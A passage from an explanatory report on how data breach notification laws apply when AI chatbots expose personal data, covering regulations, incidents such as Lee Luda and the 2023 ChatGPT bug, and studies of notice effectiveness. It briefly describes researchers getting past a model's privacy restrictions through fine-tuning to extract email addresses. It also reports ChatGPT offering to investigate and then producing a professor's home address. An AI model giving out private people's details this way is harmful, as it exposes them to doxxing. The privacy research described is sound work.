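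The woman in case A is therefore more likely to hear about the leak if the chatbot also revealed many other people's numbers, even though her risk is the same. If it revealed only hers, neither country's law would normally require a notice unless the developer knew of a particular danger to her, such as a violent former partner.

Hospitals in Canada and Australia are often covered by other rules. Many Canadian hospitals fall under provincial health privacy laws, and Ontario's requires a hospital to tell a patient at the first reasonable opportunity if someone has used or disclosed her records without authority. The hospital doesn't have to find a real risk of significant harm first. Australia's federal law covers private hospitals, while state rules generally cover public ones.

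### Korea's rule on leaks and suspected leaks

South Korea's law most strongly supports notifying the woman in case A. It has no list of protected data types and no harm threshold for notifying individuals. *Reporting on Divulgence of Personal Information*, a guide from the country's privacy regulator, the PIPC, defines a leak as losing control over someone's personal information or letting an unauthorized person access it.

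Korea's regulator, the PIPC, has also required notice for leaked contact details. A contractor for SK Telecom left a website's administrator page open to search engines for about six weeks, exposing information on 1,140 people, including names and mobile numbers. The PIPC faulted SK Telecom under an earlier version of the law for failing to notify those people and to report the leak within 24 hours. California's breach statute would not have required notice for names and mobile numbers alone.

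This doesn't settle case A, because SK Telecom had evidently not meant to publish the information, whereas the woman published her own. The developer could argue that it never controlled her number, so it couldn't have lost control of it. She could reply that the developer controls what its chatbot outputs and never meant to give her number to strangers. The PIPC's definition seems broad enough to support her reply, and the PIPC has already dealt with privacy failures by AI companies, including OpenAI and the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda.

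Korea's threshold for notifying the regulator can be higher than its threshold for notifying the individual, the reverse of the GDPR's approach. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a company must report a leak to the authorities if it involves at least 1,000 people, sensitive or unique identification information, or unauthorized access from outside, such as hacking. A leak of one phone number through an ordinary question to a chatbot might meet none of these conditions, so the company could have to notify the woman but not the regulator.

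An amendment that took effect on September 11, 2026 extends the duty to suspected leaks. BKL's *Strengthening of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that when companies learn of certain kinds of possible breach, they must promptly notify everyone whose data may have leaked. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) describes two such situations. In one, someone has accessed a system or device without authorization, and the company suspects a leak but can't easily identify the people affected. In the other, the company has confirmed that some people's data leaked, for instance because criminals are trading it, and recognizes that other people's data may have leaked too.

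The company then has 72 hours to tell people what data may be involved, when and how it may have leaked, how to limit the damage, and how to seek redress. The regulator is allowing a guidance period until the end of 2027.

The second situation could have large consequences for AI developers. Suppose researchers extract 30 people's phone numbers from a chatbot, and the developer realizes the model may have revealed thousands more. On a broad reading, once the developer confirmed the 30 leaks, it would have to warn everyone else whose number the model might have revealed. If the model was trained on much of the web, the developer could hardly identify those people.

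A narrower reading seems more likely. According to Shin & Kim's *개인정보 유출 사전예방 강화를 위한 개인정보 보호법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the draft regulations mentioned only illegal access to a system and illegal trading or distribution of personal data. A researcher who sends ordinary prompts to a public chatbot probably does neither. Someone who extracted thousands of numbers and offered them for sale would fit the rule much better, and so would a thief who broke into the hospital's system and copied its model.

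### Scraping as a breach at the source

In case A, another company might owe the woman a notice long before the chatbot reveals her number. Privacy authorities from 16 jurisdictions, including Canada, Australia and the UK, endorsed the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024). It repeats their 2023 warning that mass scraping of personal information can be a reportable data breach in many jurisdictions, even when the information is publicly accessible.

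The warning mainly addresses social media companies and other websites that host personal data. If a developer's software unlawfully copied the whole forum, the breach would be the forum's, and its operator would have to consider whether to report it. That could help the woman, because the operator, unlike the developer, may have her email address. The authorities expect small and medium-sized companies to protect their users from scraping too, but accept that no measure stops all of it.

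Such a notice would have serious limits. The operator might never detect the scraping, and in Canada or Australia it would still have to assess the likely harm. If it wrote to her, it could tell her that someone had copied her post, but not that a model would reveal her number years later. If the forum had licensed its posts to the developer, the copying would not be an intrusion. However, the authorities say that a contract alone doesn't make scraping lawful and that the forum must be open about what it permits.

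The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its co-signatories remind companies that they must follow privacy law when they train AI on scraped data. They don't say that a model's output can be a reportable breach.

### AI incident laws inform officials

Newer laws require AI companies to report certain incidents, but they focus on larger dangers and don't give affected individuals a right to be told.

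California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model and a loss of control that injures someone. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so stealing a model that had memorized people's phone numbers wouldn't by itself qualify on that ground.

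The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" more broadly. The term includes infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, including data protection, so a model leak could arguably count. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, though in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

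Neither article requires the company to tell the person whose data leaked. A report could still help if officials passed it to a privacy regulator, which might then order a notice under the GDPR. The woman in case A would get a notice this way only if each of those steps happened.

The table applies each law to the two cases, assuming that the law covers the company or hospital in question.

| Law | Case A: number from a forum post | Case B: notes shown to an uninvolved employee |
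|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Disputed whether it is a breach; individual notice only if risk is high | Likely a breach; individual notice only if risk is high |
| California breach statute | No; phone numbers aren't listed | Medical data is listed, but the good-faith employee exception may apply |
| CCPA as amended by AB 1008 | No breach notice duty | No breach notice duty |
| HIPAA | Doesn't apply | Yes, unless an exception applies or the hospital shows a low probability of compromise |
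| FTC health rule | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to HIPAA-covered hospitals |
| Canada | Only with a real risk of significant harm | Depends on the province; probably yes in Ontario |
| Australia | Only if serious harm is likely | Private hospitals: only if serious harm is likely |
| South Korea | Arguable; no harm threshold | Probably yes; no harm threshold |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Officials only, if it is a serious incident | Officials only, if the system is high-risk and the incident serious |

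## Who was told when AI services exposed personal data

Since 2021, AI services have exposed personal data in several well-documented incidents. A Korean chatbot replied to users with real people's private messages, and a software bug showed ChatGPT subscribers each other's details. Researchers extracted journalists' email addresses from an OpenAI model, and chatbots gave out private phone numbers to people looking for a pharmacy or a payment app. The ChatGPT bug is the only case in which it is clear that the company wrote to the people affected.

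### Lee Luda's borrowed replies

Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month around the start of 2021. Its developer, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab, had built it from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. Scatter Lab had collected these conversations through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, found that the company had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting their names, mobile numbers and addresses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

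Scatter Lab's chatbot replied by selecting a message from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties, so it could expose personal information without memorizing it. A stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had written to a friend or partner. Scatter Lab had also posted its AI models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they stayed from October 2019 to January 2021. The posted material included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and details of users' relationships.

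The scandal began with complaints that the chatbot made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, rather than with concerns about privacy. News coverage of the complaints led the PIPC to open an investigation on January 12, 2021. That month, some Science of Love users were preparing a class action over the alleged leak, Asia Business Daily reported. It isn't clear whether Scatter Lab ever wrote to its users individually. Even a letter to all 600,000 could have missed many of the people concerned, because a private chat has at least two participants and one of them may never have installed either app.

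In April 2021 the PIPC found eight violations by Scatter Lab and imposed a total penalty of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. Yonhap described the penalty as punishment for leaking personal information, but most of the violations that the Future of Privacy Forum describes concern how Scatter Lab used the data. For example, the PIPC decided that users could not have understood from the phrase "New Service Development" in the apps' terms that their messages would go into a chatbot. None of the violations the Forum describes is a failure to tell users about a leak.

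On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in favor of users who had sued Scatter Lab, finding that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that the training counted as scientific research. It awarded each affected plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290). Scatter Lab appealed the following month, according to Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

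The regulator's penalty was about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users. If all of them had sued and received the lowest award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the penalty. The court's award went only to the plaintiffs, so a user who never heard about the case got nothing from it. A notice can help people use their legal rights in such cases, although here much of that help seems to have come from news coverage.

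### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

The best-documented individual notices from an AI company followed a service leak unrelated to what ChatGPT's model had learned. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the cause. To avoid querying its main database for every request, OpenAI kept copies of user information in a temporary store called a cache, which its servers reached through a pool of shared connections. A request went in at one end of a connection, and the answer came out at the other.

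The software that managed these connections had a bug. If a request was canceled after it was sent but before its response came back, the next request on that connection could receive the response instead. This usually produced an error message. Occasionally the leftover data matched the type the next request expected, so the system accepted it and showed one user's information to another. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused a surge in canceled requests.

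A bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and, after investigating further, found that the bug might also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2 percent of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. This information included names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiration dates of credit cards. Some confirmation emails had also gone to the wrong subscribers.

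Subscribers could hardly have discovered the leak themselves, since their details had appeared on someone else's screen. OpenAI combined several data sources to identify them and told them that their payment information might have been exposed. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information* reproduces a post from March 24, four days after the leak, in which the company said it had contacted those who might be affected.

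OpenAI wrote to everyone whose payment information could have been revealed, without waiting for proof that a stranger had seen a particular person's details. It believed that the number of people whose data had actually been revealed was "extremely low". A developer could apply the same standard to a model leak, but it would first need a list of the people who might be affected, as OpenAI had with its subscribers. OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't mention individual messages to people whose chat titles had been visible, even though a title can reveal an illness or a divorce.

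The leak led to penalties in two countries, but neither penalty was for failing to tell users. In July 2023 the PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) for not reporting the leak to the regulator within the 24 hours Korean law then allowed. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* says 687 Korean subscribers were affected. The PIPC also recommended improvements and said it would check that OpenAI complied, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*.

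### The Italian fine that a court annulled

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took much stronger action. News reports about the March 2023 leak prompted it to investigate, and on March 30 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on April 11 but ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including a campaign in the main Italian media, by May 15, to inform people how ChatGPT processes personal data.

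On December 20, 2024, the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI 15 million euros ($15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*) in a decision dated November 2. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the leak to it, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, explaining its practices poorly, having no system for checking users' ages, and not carrying out the campaign as ordered. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

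Such a campaign would have been a national public notice. It could have reached ChatGPT's users and people who had never opened an account but whose data OpenAI had scraped. None of them would have learned from it whether a model could output their own details.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. It did so on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to the leak. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU normally answers to a single lead regulator for processing that affects several countries. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have handed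 the case to Ireland.

The Garante argued that it could keep handling violations that were complete by that date, such as a missed deadline for reporting a leak, and hand over only the continuing ones. The judge disagreed because an authority would then have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before anyone knew whether it had the power to decide the case.

OpenAI had also disputed the charge that it should have reported the leak to the Garante, but the court did not rule on this because it had already annulled the decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes too far in describing the judgment as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. Neither the judgment nor the annulled fine establishes whether OpenAI met its duty to report.

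### An email from a researcher

In November 2023, Jeremy White of the New York Times received an email he called alarming from Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University Bloomington whom he did not know. Zhu said he had obtained White's email address from OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The address was on a list of work and personal addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees, which Zhu's team had extracted that fall. White describes the incident in *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (Oman Observer, 2024).

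Researchers found a way around a model's restrictions on answering questions about private information. Fine-tuning can bring out data that ordinary prompts miss. In *The Janus Interface* (2023), fine-tuning GPT-2 models on just 30 examples increased the number of personal details recovered more than tenfold.

The model could plausibly have memorized the addresses on Zhu's list, but it could also have guessed some of the work addresses from reporters' names. The personal addresses are better evidence of memorization because they are usually harder to guess.

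Zhu contacted several people based on the model's output, according to International Business Times UK's *New Study Links OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo To Alarming Privacy Threats*. Extraction researchers usually mask people's details and warn only the developer. Contacting people was unusually easy in this case because Zhu could write to the leaked addresses, and a reply would confirm that an address was real.

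White said his address was no secret, so he had little to do in response to the warning. What he learned from it about the model mattered more. The warning came from the people who had got past OpenAI's restrictions. International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI responded by stressing its opposition to requests for private data.

### Calls meant for a pharmacy

By 2026, people were learning that chatbots had given out their phone numbers when strangers contacted them. MIT Technology Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, by Eileen Guo, describes several cases. In mid-March, Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software developer, received a WhatsApp message from someone who needed help with an account at PayBox, a payment app. Abraham doesn't work for PayBox and assumed the message was spam. When he asked where the person had found his number, they sent a screenshot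 of Google's chatbot Gemini presenting it as PayBox's customer service line.

Abraham then searched for his number and found that someone had posted it once, in 2015, on a local question-and-answer site. This is the closest real counterpart to case A, in which a chatbot gives a stranger the mobile number that a woman once posted on a forum. But it isn't clear that Gemini had memorized the number. It might have found the old page through a web search or made up a number that happened to be Abraham's.

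Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it first appears, because many made-up numbers in a valid format belong to someone, who will then get the message. When Abraham asked Gemini for PayBox's number, it gave him another stranger's. When Guo asked, it gave her the number of a credit card company that works with PayBox. The 2015 post is some evidence that the number came from a source, but it isn't strong, because many phone numbers have appeared online at some point.

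In April, Gemini gave out the personal phone number of Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, when her colleague Meira Gilbert asked for Eiger's contact information by name. A model has practically no chance of guessing a named person's ten-digit number, so it must have come from training data or a live search. Eiger had put the number online the previous year for a workshop, and a tool that searches several public training datasets did not find it. A live search therefore seems at least as likely as memorization, although Google's own training data could still have contained the number.

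Eiger's number was technically public, but Gilbert said she would not have found it in ordinary search results. Both noticed that Gemini had made it available to everyone, although Eiger had shared it with one audience.

The students also tested ChatGPT on a professor. It first replied that the information wasn't available, then offered to try a more "investigative" approach if they supplied a likely neighborhood or the name of a possible co-owner. With that help, it produced the professor's home address, the home's purchase price and the name of the professor's spouse, all from city property records. In this case, the evidence suggests that ChatGPT searched public records rather than recalling memorized data.

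The journalist Matt Novak discovered the exposure himself. He writes that when he asked ChatGPT for his phone number, it gave him one he had used for many years but no longer had. The model could have memorized the number from old text or retrieved it from an old web page. Someone else may have that number now, with even less reason than Novak to suspect that a chatbot connects it with his name.

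Home addresses have come to light mainly through deliberate tests. In one, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave out private people's current addresses. The privacy group EPIC tried other chatbots, and its *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* reports that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first. Gemini also initially refused to give Guo Eiger's number, but then gave it to her.

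### One man's number for several businesses

*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, who gave only his first name, Fernando, received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach businesses he had nothing to do with. The first was from an angry woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. A Russian man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT.

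Experts disagree about why the chatbots gave out Fernando's number. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a business. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the chatbots may be retrieving it from pages that associate it with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may be generating it without any such record, according to Elia's *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026). Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google also suggested the models hallucinated the number, and that an ordinary search for it found nothing.

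Some arithmetic helps to narrow this down. Suppose, generously, that people had contacted ten million Spanish mobile numbers that chatbots had made up, and that every one of 100 million possible numbers was equally likely each time. On average, each number would have come up 0.1 times. The expected count of numbers that came up exactly eight times is

100,000,000 × e^(−0.1) × 0.1⁸ ÷ 8! ≈ 0.00002

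The chance of such a case anywhere in Spain would therefore be only about 1 in 45,000. This assumes that chatbots led to all eight contacts, but Fernando could confirm the source of only some of them. If only three came from chatbots, that would be an unremarkable coincidence, because thousands of numbers would have come up three times.

If chatbots were behind all eight, simple coincidence is a poor explanation, but Hernández-Orallo's is still possible. He points out that language models don't choose digits evenly, so they may produce some numbers far more often than others, even if those numbers never appeared in a business listing. Google and OpenAI could test these explanations by searching their training data for the number and checking whether the chatbots had run a web search. An old listing in the training data would support Fernando's suspicion.

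One woman's privacy also suffered when she messaged Fernando, thinking she was writing to a clinic. Her message was about vaginal laser treatment for menopause symptoms, and it came with her name and profile photo. He blocked her immediately, and she may still not know that a stranger read it. She would not be on any list of people whose data a model had memorized.

Google and OpenAI let people object or ask for corrections, but the process can be slow. Abraham wrote to Google on March 17, and the company replied 48 days later, on May 4, asking for documents he had already sent. A Reddit user told a similar story, which Guo could not verify, of getting calls for a month from people looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. The user said they had asked Google to block the number and had not heard back.

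Nobody knows how common these cases are. DeleteMe, which charges to remove people's information from the internet, told Guo that customer inquiries about generative AI had risen by 400 percent in seven months, to a few thousand. The company benefits from such concerns, and an inquiry isn't a confirmed leak, but the figure suggests that more people are worried than the handful in news stories.

### Account holders and everyone else

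The people OpenAI wrote to in 2023 were paying customers. Most of the others found out by accident or because somebody ran a test.

| Case | Where the data came from | How the person found out |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda | A database of replies; files on GitHub | Apparently news coverage |
| ChatGPT bug | OpenAI's cache of account data | A message from OpenAI |
| New York Times staff | Probably the model, at least in part | An email from a researcher |
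| Abraham | Not established | A stranger's message and screenshot |
| Eiger | Training data or web search | A colleague's test |
| Novak | Training data or web search | His own test |
| Fernando | Not established | Strangers' messages and a screenshot |

A company can notify people who have accounts with it, but it doesn't always do so. Scatter Lab had collected the messages through its own apps, so it could reach people much more easily than a company that scrapes the web, yet they seem to have heard about the scandal before any notice from the company. Facebook could message its own users but chose not to notify the 533 million people in its 2021 leak. OpenAI had a subscriber list, a known nine-hour window, and payment data that clearly called for a warning. Most model leaks have none of these.

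When notification is left to strangers, whether a person learns that a chatbot has exposed their data depends heavily on luck. The user has to act on the chatbot's answer, the person who gets the call has to ask where the number came from, and the user has to be willing to explain. Abraham nearly dismissed the message he received as spam. A person whose home address a chatbot gives out may get no message at all, because a user can go to the house without contacting them first.

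None of the accounts of the New York Times, Abraham, Eiger, Novak or Fernando cases describes a developer telling someone on its own initiative that a model had output their details. This is weak evidence about what developers do in general, because a private letter about one phone number would rarely make the news, and people who were warned quickly would have less reason to go to a journalist.

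A developer can have something useful to tell people even when it can't prove memorization. Once Abraham had complained, Google knew his name, his number and what the chatbot had said. If Google still had the relevant logs, it could have searched them for his number and told him whether Gemini had given it to anyone else, which he couldn't find out for himself.

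## What breach notices have achieved

OpenAI's 2023 warning may have helped some ChatGPT subscribers watch for fraud, but nobody appears to have measured how they responded. The evidence on what notices achieve comes from ordinary breaches, mostly in the United States. Researchers there have compared states with and without notification laws, examined credit files, and recorded whether people changed their passwords.

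### Identity theft before and after the laws

Identity theft can fall for reasons unrelated to a notification law, so researchers compare the change in a state that passed one with the change over the same period in a state that did not. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates this with Colorado, which had adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had not. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico.

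Estimated effect = (89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −8

Colorado would have had 97 reports per 100,000 people instead of 89 if it had followed New Mexico's path. The estimate depends on the assumption that Colorado would have followed that path.

States adopted their breach notice laws at different times. California's took effect in 2003, eight states followed in 2005, and 19 more in 2006. A state that adopted its law in 2008 can therefore serve as a comparison for one that adopted in 2005. Comparing a single pair of states proves little, because something else may have changed in one of them. When many states are compared, another cause could produce the same pattern only if it occurred in one state after another at about the same time as the law.

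Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, applied this idea to identity theft complaints that the FTC received from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. They divided each year in two, which gave them 800 observations. In simplified form, their model is

log(reports) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors + error

Here "law" is 1 if a state's law was in force during that half-year and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect for nationwide changes. The other factors include income, unemployment and population. β is the remaining change that coincides with a state's own law.

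*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) found that US state disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. The paper describes this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but its model measures all reported identity theft. If breaches caused 35 percent of identity theft, the highest share the paper cites, the laws would have prevented about one in six breach-related thefts.

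That would be a substantial benefit, but the estimate varies with the data and method. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early version, which used data up to 2007, found a reduction of just 2 percent. A later manuscript put it at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. When Romanosky and colleagues analyzed the theft rate instead of its logarithm, the reduction was 4.1 percent and only marginally significant. They found a clear effect about a year after adoption but not at six or 18 months, and stricter laws did not reduce theft more than weaker ones. They suggest that the first notices made people more careful for a while.

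Complaints are also an imperfect measure of crime. In a January 2025 survey described in *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026), Canadians had reported only 31 percent of their cyber incidents and 27 percent of their data breaches. Underreporting can distort a comparison between states only if the reporting rate changes, but a breach letter might change it by prompting a victim to report a theft. The studies would then understate how much the laws helped. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and their result held.

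Kesari re-examined the question using data up to 2020 and the synthetic control method. This method compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of states without one, chosen so that the mix's theft rate closely matched the state's before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates afterwards. Kesari also estimated the effect of individual provisions.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
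|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify individuals | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the key is stolen too | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The figure for the basic duty is close to the 2011 estimate. The figure for regulators suggests that reporting breaches to them can protect people, which is relevant to the EU's plan to raise the threshold for such reports. But the last row seems to support the plan, since laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches were associated with more identity theft. Kesari calls that result counterintuitive. Pointless letters may have made people less attentive, or the letters may have led more people to report thefts.

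There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The summary of results gives no margins of error, and for deadlines the artificial states matched the real ones poorly even before the laws. Kesari reports that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite for deadlines, encryption rules and low-risk exemptions. Despite the 5.6 percent estimate, Kesari writes that there is little evidence that the basic duty to notify affected identity theft.

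Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but they found no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019.

The benefit may have faded, or it may have spread to other states. A company has to follow the law of the state where its customers live, so a national retailer that tightened its security because of California's law also protected customers in Texas. When Texas later passed its own law, there was less left to improve, so a comparison between states would show little effect. The studies can't separate these explanations. They support a modest early benefit, but they give little reason to think that another law requiring only letters to individuals would reduce identity theft further.

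### Whether companies became more careful

Notification laws are also supposed to make companies prevent breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says the laws are meant to work mainly because companies want to protect their reputations and sales, and calls the question of whether they do work "far from settled".

Studies disagree on whether breach notification laws reduce the number of breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood used records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, and found that the laws did not change the number or size of breaches. Laws that let people sue did no better. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, also compared states that adopted laws at different times, but they looked at individual companies and found significantly fewer breaches under the laws.

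Both studies can count only the breaches that became public, and a notification law changes the share that do. Suppose companies suffer 100 breaches a year, of which 40 become public. If a law reduces the total to 80 but causes half of them to become public, the public count is still 40, and the law appears not to have reduced breaches. Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead of breaches partly for this reason.

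Financial data offers indirect evidence of the laws' effects. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that investors demanded a lower return from companies after the laws passed, which suggests that investors saw less risk. Companies also became more likely to increase their spending on cybersecurity. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after the laws passed and interpreted this as a sign that breaches had become riskier for them. Managers evidently responded to the laws, but a company can respond by setting aside cash for breaches instead of working to prevent them.

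The threat to reputation seems weaker than lawmakers hoped. RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016), a summary of a national survey by the American research organization, reports that few consumers penalized hacked companies. Romanosky and colleagues give the example of the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47 percent. They also cite research that found a company's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on the day the company disclosed a privacy breach, but soon recovered.

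Companies can also send notices that reveal very little. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, counted a record 3,322 data compromises in the United States in 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026), only 30 percent of companies gave details of what had happened, although nearly all companies used to. Without those details, customers can't tell a careless company from an unlucky one, and competitors can't learn from the company's mistakes.

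### What recipients did

In 2012 hackers took tax records covering 3.8 million taxpayers and 1.9 million dependents from the South Carolina Department of Revenue (Maxfield, *Data Breaches*). Mikhed and Vogan (2018), in *How data breaches affect consumer credit*, used the breach as a natural experiment, comparing people whose data the hackers had taken with people who had only been exposed to news about it.

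Some of those directly affected checked their credit files or froze them. A freeze stops lenders from seeing the file, which makes it hard for a thief to open an account in someone else's name. Most were probably taking precautions. In *Consumer Use of Fraud Alerts and Credit Freezes*, Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2014) examined anonymized credit files and concluded that people who requested a freeze or a basic fraud alert after the breach were generally trying to prevent fraud, not responding to it. These people kept using their existing credit cards and didn't switch lenders.

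People who had only seen the news hardly reacted. This suggests that people act when they know a breach involves them personally. It doesn't prove that a public announcement is useless to the people it concerns, because those who only saw the news had little reason to freeze their credit.

Reported rates of response to breach notices vary widely. RAND surveyed 2,038 adults in May and June 2015 for its report *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*. Twenty-six percent remembered receiving a notice in the previous 12 months, and 62 percent of respondents accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. Yet Romanosky and colleagues collected figures showing that fewer than 10 percent of 163,000 people took up free monitoring after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint. They also cite a survey that found 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored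 breach letters.

Part of the gap probably arises because the RAND survey relied on people remembering a notice, and someone who threw the letter away unopened is unlikely to remember it. ChoicePoint's figure covers everyone offered the service, so it is a better guide to how people respond to a large mailing, although it comes from a single breach about two decades ago.

The RAND survey also found that 44 percent of the people notified already knew about the breach. The letter could still confirm that their own data was involved or offer them a free service.

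It is harder to tell whether a notice saves the recipient money. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compared identity theft victims who had received a breach notice with victims who hadn't. In 2008 the average cost was about $429 for those with a notice and $717 for those without. By 2021 the averages were nearly equal, at $222 and $223. Notices may not have caused the 2008 difference, since the two groups may have suffered different kinds of theft. If they did, one possible reason the difference disappeared is that banks got better at catching fraud themselves, so a warning now adds less.

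Even people who know about a serious breach often do nothing to protect themselves. In 2017 the credit reporting agency Equifax disclosed a breach that affected nearly 147 million people. Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 consumers about it for *I've Got Nothing to Lose*. According to the University of Michigan, 19 knew about the breach and understood the danger of identity theft, but more than half of those 19 had taken no protective measures. Few knew whether the breach had affected them. A sample of 24 can't show how common this was nationally, but the interviews show that ignorance of the risk wasn't the main problem.

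Zou and Schaub, in *Beyond Mandatory*, suggest several reasons for this inaction. People think that identity theft will happen to somebody else, wait for signs of harm before doing anything, or take one precaution and assume they are safe. Some may also have sensibly decided that the effort wasn't worth it. If thieves misuse only a small share of stolen records, most people who freeze their credit will not have needed to.

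Many people don't change their passwords after a breach either, though doing so is easier than freezing credit. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (2020) used records of the passwords that 249 people entered. Of the 63 who had accounts on websites that had announced a breach, only 21 changed their passwords on those sites, eight of them within three months. Most of the new passwords were no stronger than the old ones, and many resembled them. The sample is small, and because the researchers dated the breaches by public announcement, some of the 63 may never have received or read a notice.

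### Breaches people never heard about

A notice can't help people who don't receive or understand it. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, looked up the email addresses of 413 people in records of known breaches and showed each person up to three breaches that had exposed their data. Seventy-three percent had been affected by at least one breach, and the average was 5.36. Participants hadn't known about 74 percent of the breaches they were shown, a finding that *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026) still cites.

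Companies didn't necessarily fail to send notices in 74 percent of cases, since some participants may have forgotten an email they received, and the law may not have required a notice for every breach. But most of the breaches never made the news, so people who got no notice had little chance of hearing about them another way.

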